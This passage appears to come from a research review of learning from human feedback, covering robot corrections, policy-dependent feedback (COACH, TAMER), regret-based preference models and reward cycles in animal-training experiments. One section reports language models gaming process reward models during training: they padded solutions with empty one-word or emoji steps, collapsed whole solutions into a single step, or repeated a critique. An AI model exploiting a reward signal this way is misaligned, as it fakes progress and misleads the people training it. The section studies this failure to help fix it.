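A person may also give an odd push because they care about something missing from the robot's list of features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also brought the arm closer to the table, so the robot wrongly learns to stay near the table.

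Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the changes that the robot can measure. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table will push it straight down. If the push went mostly sideways, a much smaller one would have lowered the arm just as far, so the person probably had something else in mind. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, write the estimate as

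β = k / (2λ × (effort spent² − least effort needed²))

where k is the number of directions in which the person can apply force and λ sets the cost of effort. This is the β of the noisily rational model, except that the robot now estimates it from each push. A high value leads to a normal update of the weights, and a low one to a small update or none.

To find out which estimates to expect, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a robot arm carrying a cup, with one correction per run. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was correcting. In a second experiment with 12 participants, the new method reduced regret (the gap between the robot's behaviour and the desired behaviour) when the model lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when the model included it. Participants also noticed less unintended learning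 with the new method.

This robot's response to the first push on the grocery bag depends on the geometry, because its estimate of β depends only on effort and not on whether the push made things better or worse. If the dry spot lies in line with the two arms, pushing one arm straight towards it is also the most efficient way to squeeze the bag. The robot would then be confident that the person meant to squeeze the bag, and would fully learn the wrong lesson.

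Suppose the dry spot lies at an angle of 60 degrees to the line between the arms. The person could have squeezed the bag just as much with half the force by pushing along that line. Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature, so the robot could learn about place from this push while largely ignoring the change in shape. But the second push runs at the same angle, so the robot would largely ignore the recovery too. It wouldn't wrongly conclude that the person doesn't care about the groceries, but it wouldn't learn that they do.

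Bobu and colleagues also describe a fuller version, too slow to use during a push, in which the robot considers every combination of goal and β. If the robot's list of goals includes the careless goal, that goal explains the squeeze well, and the robot has no reason to doubt its list. The robot will find the push hard to explain only if every goal on the list penalises the squeeze heavily.

They suggest that a robot in that position respond differently depending on the setting. One that is working jointly with a person could stop and ask what they meant, which would suit a corrective plan well. One that is assisting a person could dismiss the push and carry on with its original task. Dismissing the first push does little harm to what the robot learns, since a learner that uses only the second push still reaches the right goal eventually. But it could ruin the plan physically, because if the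 first arm returns to its old path, the second push opens a gap instead of closing one.

Telling the two explanations apart takes more than one correction. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may be able to explain each correction with some goal on its list, and discover only after many corrections that no single goal explains them all. A corrective plan can produce the same pattern if the robot interprets each push separately. For example, one push might seem to show indifference to the bag's shape, and the next might only restore that shape. The robot could then wrongly conclude that it lacks a feature, when its mistake was interpreting the pushes one at a time.

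Their method is not designed to detect such plans. It assumes that the person doesn't plan around the robot's response, and its expected values of β come from people who made a single correction per run. Li and colleagues compared the sequence reading only with the independent and final readings, so their experiment doesn't show how a robot that discounts unexplained pushes would handle the bag.

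### Research on corrections in 2026

Three papers from 2026 find new information in corrections: when a person intervenes, how the robot behaves before and after, and changes to the scene. None of them models a planned series of corrections.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm that put shaped blocks into matching coloured holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm at any time. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed paths planned in advance.

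The researchers trained a neural network to predict when a person would intervene, given the robot arm's motion and a possible goal. They then combined this prediction with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections that began within the first 90% of the arm's path, the combination located the goal better than either source alone. The advantage disappeared when they included corrections that began later. Timing also added nothing when they used the point where the person let go, because that point was usually very close to the goal.

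Participants could intervene several times in one attempt, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the first correction to keep the problem manageable. This avoids having to decide whether corrections are independent of each other, but it would be a poor choice for the grocery bag, where the first correction is misleading. Their formula also multiplies the probability of the timing by the probability of the movement, which treats the two as independent once the goal is known.

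They do find that interventions depend on the past in one way. Their network predicted interventions better from several features of the arm's motion over time than from a standard measure of path efficiency, and they conclude that people respond to the course of the motion as well as to its current state. This links a correction to what the robot did earlier, but not to the person's other corrections.

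Wang and Fitzgerald use data from the same experiment to study 876 corrections, and they consider more of what happens before and after each intervention. For the period after it, they compare the corrected movement with the one the robot had planned. For the period before it, their most successful rule assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, so it ranks each moment above the next. The "temporal preferences" in their title therefore concern time within one intervention, and the method still treats separate corrections as independent.

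Their results also show how a test can favour an assumption that doesn't hold for planned corrections. One version requires the corrected movement to be better than the planned one on average, which allows for a temporary setback. A stricter version requires it to be better at each of 30 matched points along the way, so it treats every setback as evidence about what the person wants. The stricter version located the goal far more accurately, with an average error of 0.07 against 0.70 (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence). But this task needed no detour, because a person could simply take one arm and guide it to a hole. If a task did require a detour, the stricter version would be wrong at every point along it.

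In the grocery bag example, the rules for what precedes and what follows a correction could contradict each other. The rule for what follows a correction treats the squeezed bag as better than the bag before the first push, but the rule for what precedes a correction treats the squeezed bag as worse, because the person intervened again soon afterwards. Under the careful goal, the second rule is right. Wang and Fitzgerald train a separate value function for each rule and average the scores, so neither function would correct the other.

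*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* addresses the side effects of corrections more directly. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, they also change its posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the table. In this method, the robot instead repeats the same motion while the person moves the objects. Since the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit.

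In one test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop with a harmless cup beside it. None of the methods could learn from the robot's movements that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved instead, one method learned a pattern of penalties close to the correct one. The researchers made these examples themselves and have yet to study how other people would edit a scene.

Holding the robot still removes one source of instrumentally bad feedback, because a person no longer has to disturb one part of its motion to fix another. But objects can get in each other's way too. To swap a full cup and a laptop on a crowded table, a person has to put one of them somewhere temporary, and might move the cup to the table's edge, where it is more likely to fall. The learning method trains on examples that run from bad to good, and assumes that the situation improves at every step. If the swap were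 one of those examples, the robot would learn that the person prefers the cup at the edge.

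## Praise and blame that depend on how the learner already behaves

A trainer may praise an action from a poor learner and punish the same action from a good one. For example, a dog's owner would be pleased if the dog used to run through the flower beds and now takes a long detour round them, but annoyed if it already knew a short path round them. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call this feedback policy-dependent because it depends on the learner's policy (its current rule for choosing actions) as well as on the action. Policy-independent feedback depends only on how good the action is.

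To react like this, the owner needs a sense of what the dog usually does, but not a plan. In a corrective plan, a person gives one piece of feedback because of others they intend to give later. Policy-dependent feedback can also be conditionally independent, given the goal and the learner's current behaviour. But if the learner keeps no record of how it was behaving when the feedback arrived, praise and punishment for the same action will look like noise or a change of mind.

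### The virtual-dog experiment

To test whether people give such feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided it. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples of all three. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50. Negative values represented scolding and mild electric shocks, positive values represented praise and treats, and zero meant "do nothing".

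Each participant trained a dog over three walks, and the researchers fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. On the first two walks, the dog was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the third. On the last walk, every dog took the alright route. The test was the first step of that walk, which was the same for all three groups.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback on the test step | Median | Standard deviation |
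|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The group that had seen bad behaviour differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. The evidence that the bad-behaviour group's feedback was positive at all is weaker, because the result is only just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. In both versions of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues leave out the number of participants, but the means, spreads and test statistics suggest roughly 15 to 20 per group.

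The dog ignored all feedback, so people with an alright dog had watched it repeat the same fault for two walks. They may have punished it on the third because their earlier punishments had failed. Their feedback would then depend on their earlier feedback, which conditional independence rules out. The experiment can't distinguish this from a reaction to the dog's habits.

### Whether trainers simply tire

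Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. Policy-dependent feedback would explain this, because a learner that has already improved has less room to improve, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainer fatigue would explain it too.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for the results of the dog experiment. All three groups responded at the start of the third walk. The slider also returned to the middle before each step, so a tired participant who left it alone would have recorded a zero, which means fatigue could weaken responses but wouldn't turn praise into punishment.

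Longer sessions are harder to interpret. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which presents a method for learning from real-time feedback, plots the responses of 50 evaluators in bowling, treasure-hunting and hide-and-seek tasks. Evaluators gave nearly identical stretches of behaviour very different scores at different moments, which the paper treats as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. Fatigue could explain this, but so could a change in what the evaluators expected of the learner. A better test would show two groups the same clip late in a session, after one group had watched a poor learner and the other had watched a good learner for the same length of time.

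### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers' feedback roughly follows the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy. V is the long-run value of following that policy from s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual performance in that situation.

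Suppose the dog's three routes are worth 0 (through the green), 6 (the detour) and 10 (the shortest safe route). V is the average of these values, weighted by how often the dog takes each route. If the dog takes its usual route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the advantages are as follows.

| Usual route | V | Advantage of the green route | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest safe route |
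|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.8 | −0.8 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Detour | 5.9 | −5.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Shortest safe | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | 0.7 |

The detour's value is always 6, but the feedback on it changes from praise to almost nothing to punishment as the learner improves. A learner that treats the feedback as a fixed score for each route can rank the routes wrongly. If it mostly tried the detour as a beginner and the shortest route as an expert, it would score the detour at 5.2 and the shortest route, which is better, at 0.7. A learner that takes into account how it was behaving when it received the feedback can work out that the detour is better than what it did as a beginner and worse than what it does now.

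The advantage function only partly fits the results of the dog experiment. It correctly predicts praise for a bad dog that improves. But it predicts a response near zero for a dog whose behavior stays alright, and the harshest response for a good dog that gets worse. Participants punished both, and the average punishment was harsher for the dog that hadn't changed. They may have been comparing the dog's behavior with the best route as well as with its past behavior.

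### Rewarding a halfway behaviour in order to replace it

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three strategies from animal training that follow the same pattern. With *diminishing returns*, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it, just as the advantage of the shortest route falls from 9.2 to 0.7. With *differential feedback*, the trainer gives bigger rewards for bigger improvements. With *policy shaping*, the trainer rewards an inferior action while it improves on the learner's current behavior, then punishes it once the learner can do better.

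Policy shaping doesn't require foresight, but a trainer can also do it deliberately. An owner might praise the detour, planning to stop later, because a dog that avoids the flower beds will be easier to teach the short path. This owner has a corrective plan, but an owner who simply reacts could produce the same record of praise and punishment.

The plan is easier to recognise when the intermediate behaviour has no value of its own. One of the researchers wanted a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to drive to a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and rewarded it on arrival. Following the ball doesn't bring the robot closer to the cylinder unless somebody moves the ball there. The early praise therefore makes sense only given what the trainer planned to do next, and an advantage calculated only from how the robot already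 behaves would not account for that plan.

### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), around the advantage function. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the numbers θ that define the policy:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) stops actions from gaining extra weight just because the learner takes them more often.

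The rule reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for every action in a given situation. This amount cancels out because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1. Feedback that follows the advantage function meets this condition, with V as the amount subtracted.

COACH avoids misreading policy-dependent praise by treating it as a request for more of the same behavior. It learns how to behave but never infers a reward function, so it does not learn the goal behind the behavior.

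The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so COACH also needed a rule for matching feedback to actions. It applied each piece of feedback to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time, and to earlier actions with decreasing weight. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, the weight halved in less than half a second. For a special reward of +4, it faded so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the full weight. One such reward could therefore apply to the whole drive to the cylinder. COACH still processed each reward separately, so it succeeded with the ball without representing the trainer's plan.

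### How TAMER unlearns a behaviour

An older algorithm, TAMER, assumes policy-independent feedback. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed ideal policy that the trainer has in mind. Under this assumption, a good action earns the same praise however often the learner already performs it.

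MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where this assumption makes a TurtleBot robot unlearn a correct behavior. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw only the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward.

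Suppose TAMER's estimate was 8 for staying and 5 for driving forward. The trainer gave +1 to mean "right again", but TAMER treated it as a new measurement of what staying is worth and moved the estimate from 8 towards 1. Once it fell below 5, driving forward had the higher estimate. With COACH, any positive reward makes staying more likely, so the robot doesn't unlearn it when praise fades, whether because the robot has improved or because the trainer is tired.

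COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer attempted, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined separately taught parts, including driving to the cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that suit COACH, so these trials are weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do.

A simulation on a small grid tested the algorithms more systematically, with 99 runs for each combination of algorithm and feedback. When the feedback followed the advantage function, as COACH was designed for, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs failed to improve in 100 attempts. When the feedback depended only on whether each action was right, as TAMER was designed for, both did well and TAMER was slightly better. COACH did badly when feedback came only at the goal and on forbidden squares, until the researchers let that feedback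 count towards earlier actions.

### Comparisons judged by summed reward or by regret

Metz and colleagues list dependence on the learner's current policy as a general property of human feedback, and note that researchers usually consider comparisons more stable than absolute scores. In the example of the dog's three routes, the shortest route's advantage is always 4 higher than the detour's, whatever the dog's habits, because V cancels out when both options start from the same place.

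Comparisons still raise the question of what people are comparing. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

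regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the long-run value of a position if the learner behaves optimally from then on. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the crash comes after it ends. The second has less regret.

Regret also changes how a learner should interpret the first push in the example with two arms and one target. Suppose a person prefers a clip where a robot moves arm 1 to the target over one where it leaves both arms alone, with one step still to come. If the learner scores each clip by its immediate result, this preference gives odds of only 0.37 for goal A, the goal that penalises a gap. But the push has no regret under either goal, since the robot can still reach the best final score of 2. Doing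 nothing has a regret of 2 under goal A and 1 under goal B, so if the learner scores the clips by regret, the same preference gives odds of 1.20 for goal A.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a game about a delivery van and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. They measured how badly each model predicted the choices, using a loss on which guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the option people chose. The regret model is better, but neither predicts individual choices well.

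Regret also helped the learner find good behaviour from small sets of preferences, though with large sets both models always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on summed reward can fail to determine the goal, even with unlimited data. For example, a van that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination should hurry, while a van that gains 1 point per step should never arrive. Comparing equally long clips by summed reward gives the same results in both cases.

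### Regret that depends on the learner's next move

The baseline V* is the value of the best possible behaviour, not of the learner's usual behaviour, so regret in this form doesn't depend on the learner's policy. The distinction between these two baselines is not always clear. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the trainer's *desired* policy.

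*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) makes regret depend on the learner's policy again. It defines regret as V*(s) − Q(s, a), where Q is calculated as if the learner carries on as it usually does. If a robot pushes arm 1 to the target but never pushes arm 2, it ends with a score of −1 under goal A, and the first push has a regret of 3 instead of 0. If the robot in both clips would do nothing afterwards, a preference for the push again gives odds of 0.37 for goal A. Scoring the push by its immediate result is therefore correct if the judge expects no second push.

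Cho and colleagues label each clip with the policy that produced it and report significant improvements in simulated control tasks. The learner can use the label to work out what the robot would have done next, but the person comparing the clips may have expected something else.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to written reasoning. They argue that readers judge an unfinished solution by where it seems to be heading, so their preference for one early step over another may depend on how they expect each solution to continue. They report consistent gains on mathematics benchmarks and human preference data. These gains support the training method more than the theory of judgement, which rests on earlier research in cognitive psychology. The annotators also see each whole attempt before comparing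 its parts, so they may be judging with hindsight.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but a learner assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage and then uses that estimate as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is harmless if the estimate is exact. The best action in every situation then has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the learner gets the highest total by always choosing the best action.

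Errors in the estimate can do more damage, because comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether every estimate is off by the same amount. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, the learner can earn 0.1 per step by going round in circles and never finish the task. If every estimate is too low, it has a reason to finish even when continuing would be better. Using the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and 73 of those changes were in the direction expected from this reasoning. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

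Knox and colleagues also use regret to reinterpret the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers used people's comparisons of replies to train a model that scores replies, then trained the chatbot to maximise the score of each reply as if the conversation ended there. If the score is an ordinary reward, this method ignores later turns without justification. If the score is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, because the score already includes the reply's later effects. This holds only if the people comparing replies were thinking about later turns.

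Designers can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed one group of about 40 people the regret of each clip and another group of about 40 its summed reward. Both groups' choices moved towards the number they saw. Teaching people to calculate either quantity, with 10 people per group, also moved their choices towards it, but only the training in regret led to better reward functions.

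Training in summed reward carried over to a second game with different rewards, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method.

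## Rewards meant as signals and read as incentives

An owner wants their dog to walk along a path into the house without trampling the flower beds, and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The biscuit might work because the dog wants another, or because it shows the dog that the step was correct. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, call the first use reinforcement and the second communication, and test which one describes how people teach.

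If the owner is teaching a single action, such as pressing a lever, the learner behaves the same way whether it treats the reward as a signal or as an incentive. Its behaviour differs when it can return to an earlier position and earn the same reward again.

### Two ways to learn from a biscuit

A *reward-maximising* learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action a in situation s by the total feedback it expects from then on:

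Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for the action itself, and the later terms are the feedback the learner expects if it then collects as much as it can. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In every situation, the learner picks the action with the highest Q.

An *action-signalling* learner treats feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wants, which Ho and colleagues call the target policy, π*:

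P(π* | feedback so far) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × … × P(f_t | s_t, a_t, π*)

It expects reward for actions that match the target policy and punishment for the rest. In the version that people taught live, feedback f ran from −1 to 1, and each factor was

P(f | action is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2f))

P(f | action is wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(2f))

A full reward of 1 favours "right" over "wrong" by 7.4 to 1, and silence favours neither. The learner multiplies one factor per piece of feedback, which treats the pieces as conditionally independent.

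If the learner starts out considering every policy equally likely, it only has to add up the feedback it has received for each action in each place and pick the action with the highest total. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derive this for a closely related learner in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*.

### A dog that never goes indoors

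Suppose the path has three tiles, with the house after the third. The owner gives +1 for each step towards the house, including the step through the door, and −0.5 for each step back. The day ends when the dog goes in. With γ = 0.9, a reward-maximising dog on the third tile faces these choices:

| Choice on the third tile | Immediate feedback | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Go in | +1 | 1 |
| Step back, return, then go in | −0.5 | 1.21 |
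| Step back and return for ever | −0.5 | 2.11 |

The dog turns back at the door and paces between the second and third tiles, never entering the house, because each round trip brings a penalty of 0.5 and a reward of 1. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. They prove that a fixed set of rewards cannot teach a reward-maximising learner the target policy if a loop that departs from that policy brings a higher discounted total. Shortening the day may not help, because the dog can pace until just before time runs out.

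Each piece of feedback is still accurate as a signal, since walking towards the house is right and walking away from it is wrong. On the third tile, an action-signalling dog that has tried both moves once has a total of 1 for going in and −0.5 for turning back, which makes it 95% sure it should go in. Rewards earned elsewhere on the path do not count in favour of turning back, and further pacing only adds punishments to that move.

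The owner could repair the incentives by raising the reward for entering the house above 2.11, or by punishing each step back by more than 0.71. The reward needed for entering rises steeply with the dog's patience, reaching about 25 at γ = 0.99. A punishment of 1 for each step back works at any γ below 1, because it cancels the reward for the step forward. The dog would go in without any repair if γ were below about 0.82.

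### Feedback on single steps

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online helped train a "school" of 24 dogs on a three-by-three grid. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and a garden filled the remaining four tiles. Each dog took one step, and together the 24 steps covered every possible move. The participant responded to each step on a slider that ran from shock to treats, like the one in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment.

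Ho and colleagues then looked for loops in each person's responses. One loop followed the path for three steps and returned to the start through the garden. It earned an average of +1.20, even though two of its steps were on forbidden tiles. When they calculated the best behaviour for a reward-maximising dog with γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 sets of feedback led it into a cycle.

Ho and colleagues also asked participants whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to no feedback at all. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. Using these answers instead of the slider's numbers, the researchers found that 36 people had created at least one rewarding loop.

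A follow-up with 80 people found similar results for physical feedback, which might suggest reinforcement, and verbal feedback, which might suggest communication. Half the people could give only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and electric shocks, and the other half only verbal ones, such as praise and scolding. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

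### A dog that improves

A teacher might reward every step at first and stop once the dog has learned. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight "days". The dog's behaviour improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. It behaved perfectly on days six and seven, then followed the loop through the garden on day eight. Feedback on the loop still averaged +0.67. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, counts 24 people whose feedback on the loop was positive overall.

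A longer version with 41 people weakens this result. After seven perfect days, the loop earned an average of +0.19, not significantly different from zero. People still rewarded the correct steps along the path, but less than before. Some may have been weaning the dog off rewards or giving policy-dependent feedback. The dog walked only this one loop, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could still have earned a net reward by pacing along the path.

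### Live teaching, and whether people removed the cycles

In the third set of experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. The set had three experiments with 180 participants each, and each participant taught one of six algorithms for ten days of up to ten steps each. Four algorithms maximised reward, and the other two used action signalling. Of the four, two learned by trial and error and two planned ahead with a map of the grid. The learner in the first experiment was a dog that moved randomly 20% of the time. In the second it was a dog that never moved randomly, and in the third it was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

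Before recruiting anyone, Ho and colleagues used simulated teachers to check that the task was possible. Teachers who rewarded the final step highly and punished mistakes moderately, without rewarding the steps in between, succeeded with all six algorithms. Those who rewarded every correct step succeeded mainly with the two action-signalling algorithms.

The human teachers' results resembled those of the second group. They taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but were significantly more successful at getting the action-signalling learners to finish the task. The reward maximisers tended to stay on the path and collect rewards there. The maximisers that planned ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because the planners were better at finding the cycles.

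Teachers generally did not remove the cycles, even after watching learners exploit them. Rewards for the steps before the last started at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 and fell by about 0.01 to 0.03 a day. They fell no faster for reward maximisers than for action-signalling learners. In the first experiment, the planning algorithms received slightly larger rewards than the trial-and-error ones. This analysis leaves out punishments, which a teacher could also have used to break a cycle. But many learners went on circling, so any extra punishment was too weak or too rare to stop them.

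### Step scores in language-model training

Engineers have run into the same problem when training language models to solve mathematics problems. A process reward model is a program that scores each step of a written solution by how likely it is to be correct. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that was rewarded with the sum of these scores, plus a reward for the right answer. The language model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, its solution to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence scored a total of 146. Even a step consisting of the word "nothing" scored 0.13, so adding it increased the reward.

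A score of 0.98 is a reasonable judgement that a step is correct, just as a biscuit is a reasonable way to signal that a step along the path is right. Adding the scores up causes the problem, which Gao and colleagues fix by capping the total. One of their methods subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so only bad steps affect the total. With a threshold of 0.9, the word "nothing" would receive a reward of −0.77. The other method rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the terms cancel out, much as a full punishment for stepping back cancels the reward for stepping forward. Both methods made training more stable.

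Averaging the scores can create the opposite incentive. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many steps to raise the share marked correct, but also models that put a whole solution into one step when the reward was divided by the number of steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar collapse into one very long step with one choice of baseline. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two standard methods produced rising rewards, repetitive text and falling accuracy, while a method that tied each step's reward to the final outcome avoided this pattern. Wang and colleagues found a related problem with written criticism, where a model rewarded for matching human critiques learned to repeat the same critique.

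### How this differs from the robot's error

The robot with the grocery bag correctly treated a push as evidence about the person's goal, but it ignored what came next. The pacing dog does consider later steps, which is how it finds the cycle. Its mistake is to treat the biscuit as part of the goal, when the owner meant it as information about the goal.

The two problems therefore need different fixes. The robot has to interpret the pushes together, but the dog can interpret each reward separately, as long as it treats the reward as a comment on the step it just took, much as COACH does.

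This repair fails when the teacher's signals are themselves part of a plan. Chuang and colleagues designed a task that requires one. A dog stands on the last of four tiles, next to its front door, and the teacher has to train it to head for the door from every tile. The teacher must first teach the dog to walk away from the door, by rewarding wrong moves or punishing right ones, so that it reaches the tiles where it still has something to learn. The teacher must then reverse the lesson.

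The researchers recruited 791 people and gave each of them three dogs to train, with at most 40 steps per dog. They compared action-signalling learners with standard reward maximisers that had different discount factors. Some participants could preview how their feedback would change the dog's preferences.

| Learner | Success with preview | Success without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
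| Reward maximiser, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Reward maximiser, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Reward maximiser, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Action signalling, total feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Action signalling, average feedback | 27% | 26% |

The action-signalling learners did much worse than the reward maximiser with γ = 0, although neither looks ahead, probably because they keep all earlier feedback at full weight. If a teacher gives +1 three times for walking away from the door on one tile, an action-signalling learner has a total of 3 for that move and needs three punishments of −1 to return to zero. The reward maximisers in this experiment gave new feedback a weight of 0.9 and their old estimate a weight of 0.1, so a single punishment takes the estimate from 0.999 to −0.80. Forgetting quickly helps when the teacher has to reverse an earlier lesson, while the action-signalling learner still counts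 the early rewards as evidence that walking away is right.

### Do cycles show an intention to communicate?

Ho and colleagues argue that people who meant their rewards as incentives would avoid cycles, or remove them once a learner exploited them. This assumes that people can design incentives that work. But they also note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create cycles by mistake. Someone whose feedback contains a cycle may therefore have meant the rewards as incentives and designed them badly.

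The live experiments are better evidence, because the teachers could see that something was wrong. But someone who is trying to communicate should also notice when the learner doesn't understand, and try something else. People held firmly to their approach and kept rewarding the same steps, but we can't tell from this what they meant by it.

The teachers may have been thinking only one step ahead. An action-signalling learner with no initial preference between policies chooses the same actions as a learner that collects rewards but ignores the future, so success in teaching the action-signalling learner fits either explanation. Chuang and colleagues found that people taught reward maximisers best when γ was 0, and conclude that teachers assume they can predict and control a student from one moment to the next. An ideal teacher would need an average of 11 steps to teach any of these reward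 maximisers, so the differences in results come from the people teaching them. When people succeeded, they took 21 to 25 steps.

When asked about dogs' preferences, most participants expected a dog to put up with scolding to get praise later, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the researchers had written out the sequences in those questions for them. It is much harder to notice that one's own responses to 24 different dogs, shown in random order, add up to a loop with a net positive reward. Either explanation is a reason not to design a learner that maximises the long-run sum of people's step-by-step rewards.

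Another possible explanation is a general bias towards positive feedback, which Knox and Stone blame for similar cycles in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. The first experiment gives this little support, because the average response over all 24 steps was −0.03, not significantly different from zero. People used punishment as much as reward, but not where punishment would have broken the cycles.

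Many participants did not send the signals that the communication model predicts, either. In the 2019 analysis of the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants fell into a group that rewarded right actions and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. An action-signalling learner that took this feedback at face value would learn to stay on the path but not which way to walk. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have planned to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later, or may have expected the dog to know the path from the garden. But each trial used a new dog, so nobody could give a second lesson. Still, the 2015 report found only one person whose feedback fitted the reinforcement model.

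The task was also artificial in ways that make cycles more likely. The teacher had an unlimited supply of rewards, whereas a real owner runs out of biscuits. The virtual dog never got tired or hungry and had no interest in the flower beds or in getting home. Participants had to respond after every step, although they could choose to do nothing. Ho and colleagues accept that people may mix the two uses of reward in other settings.

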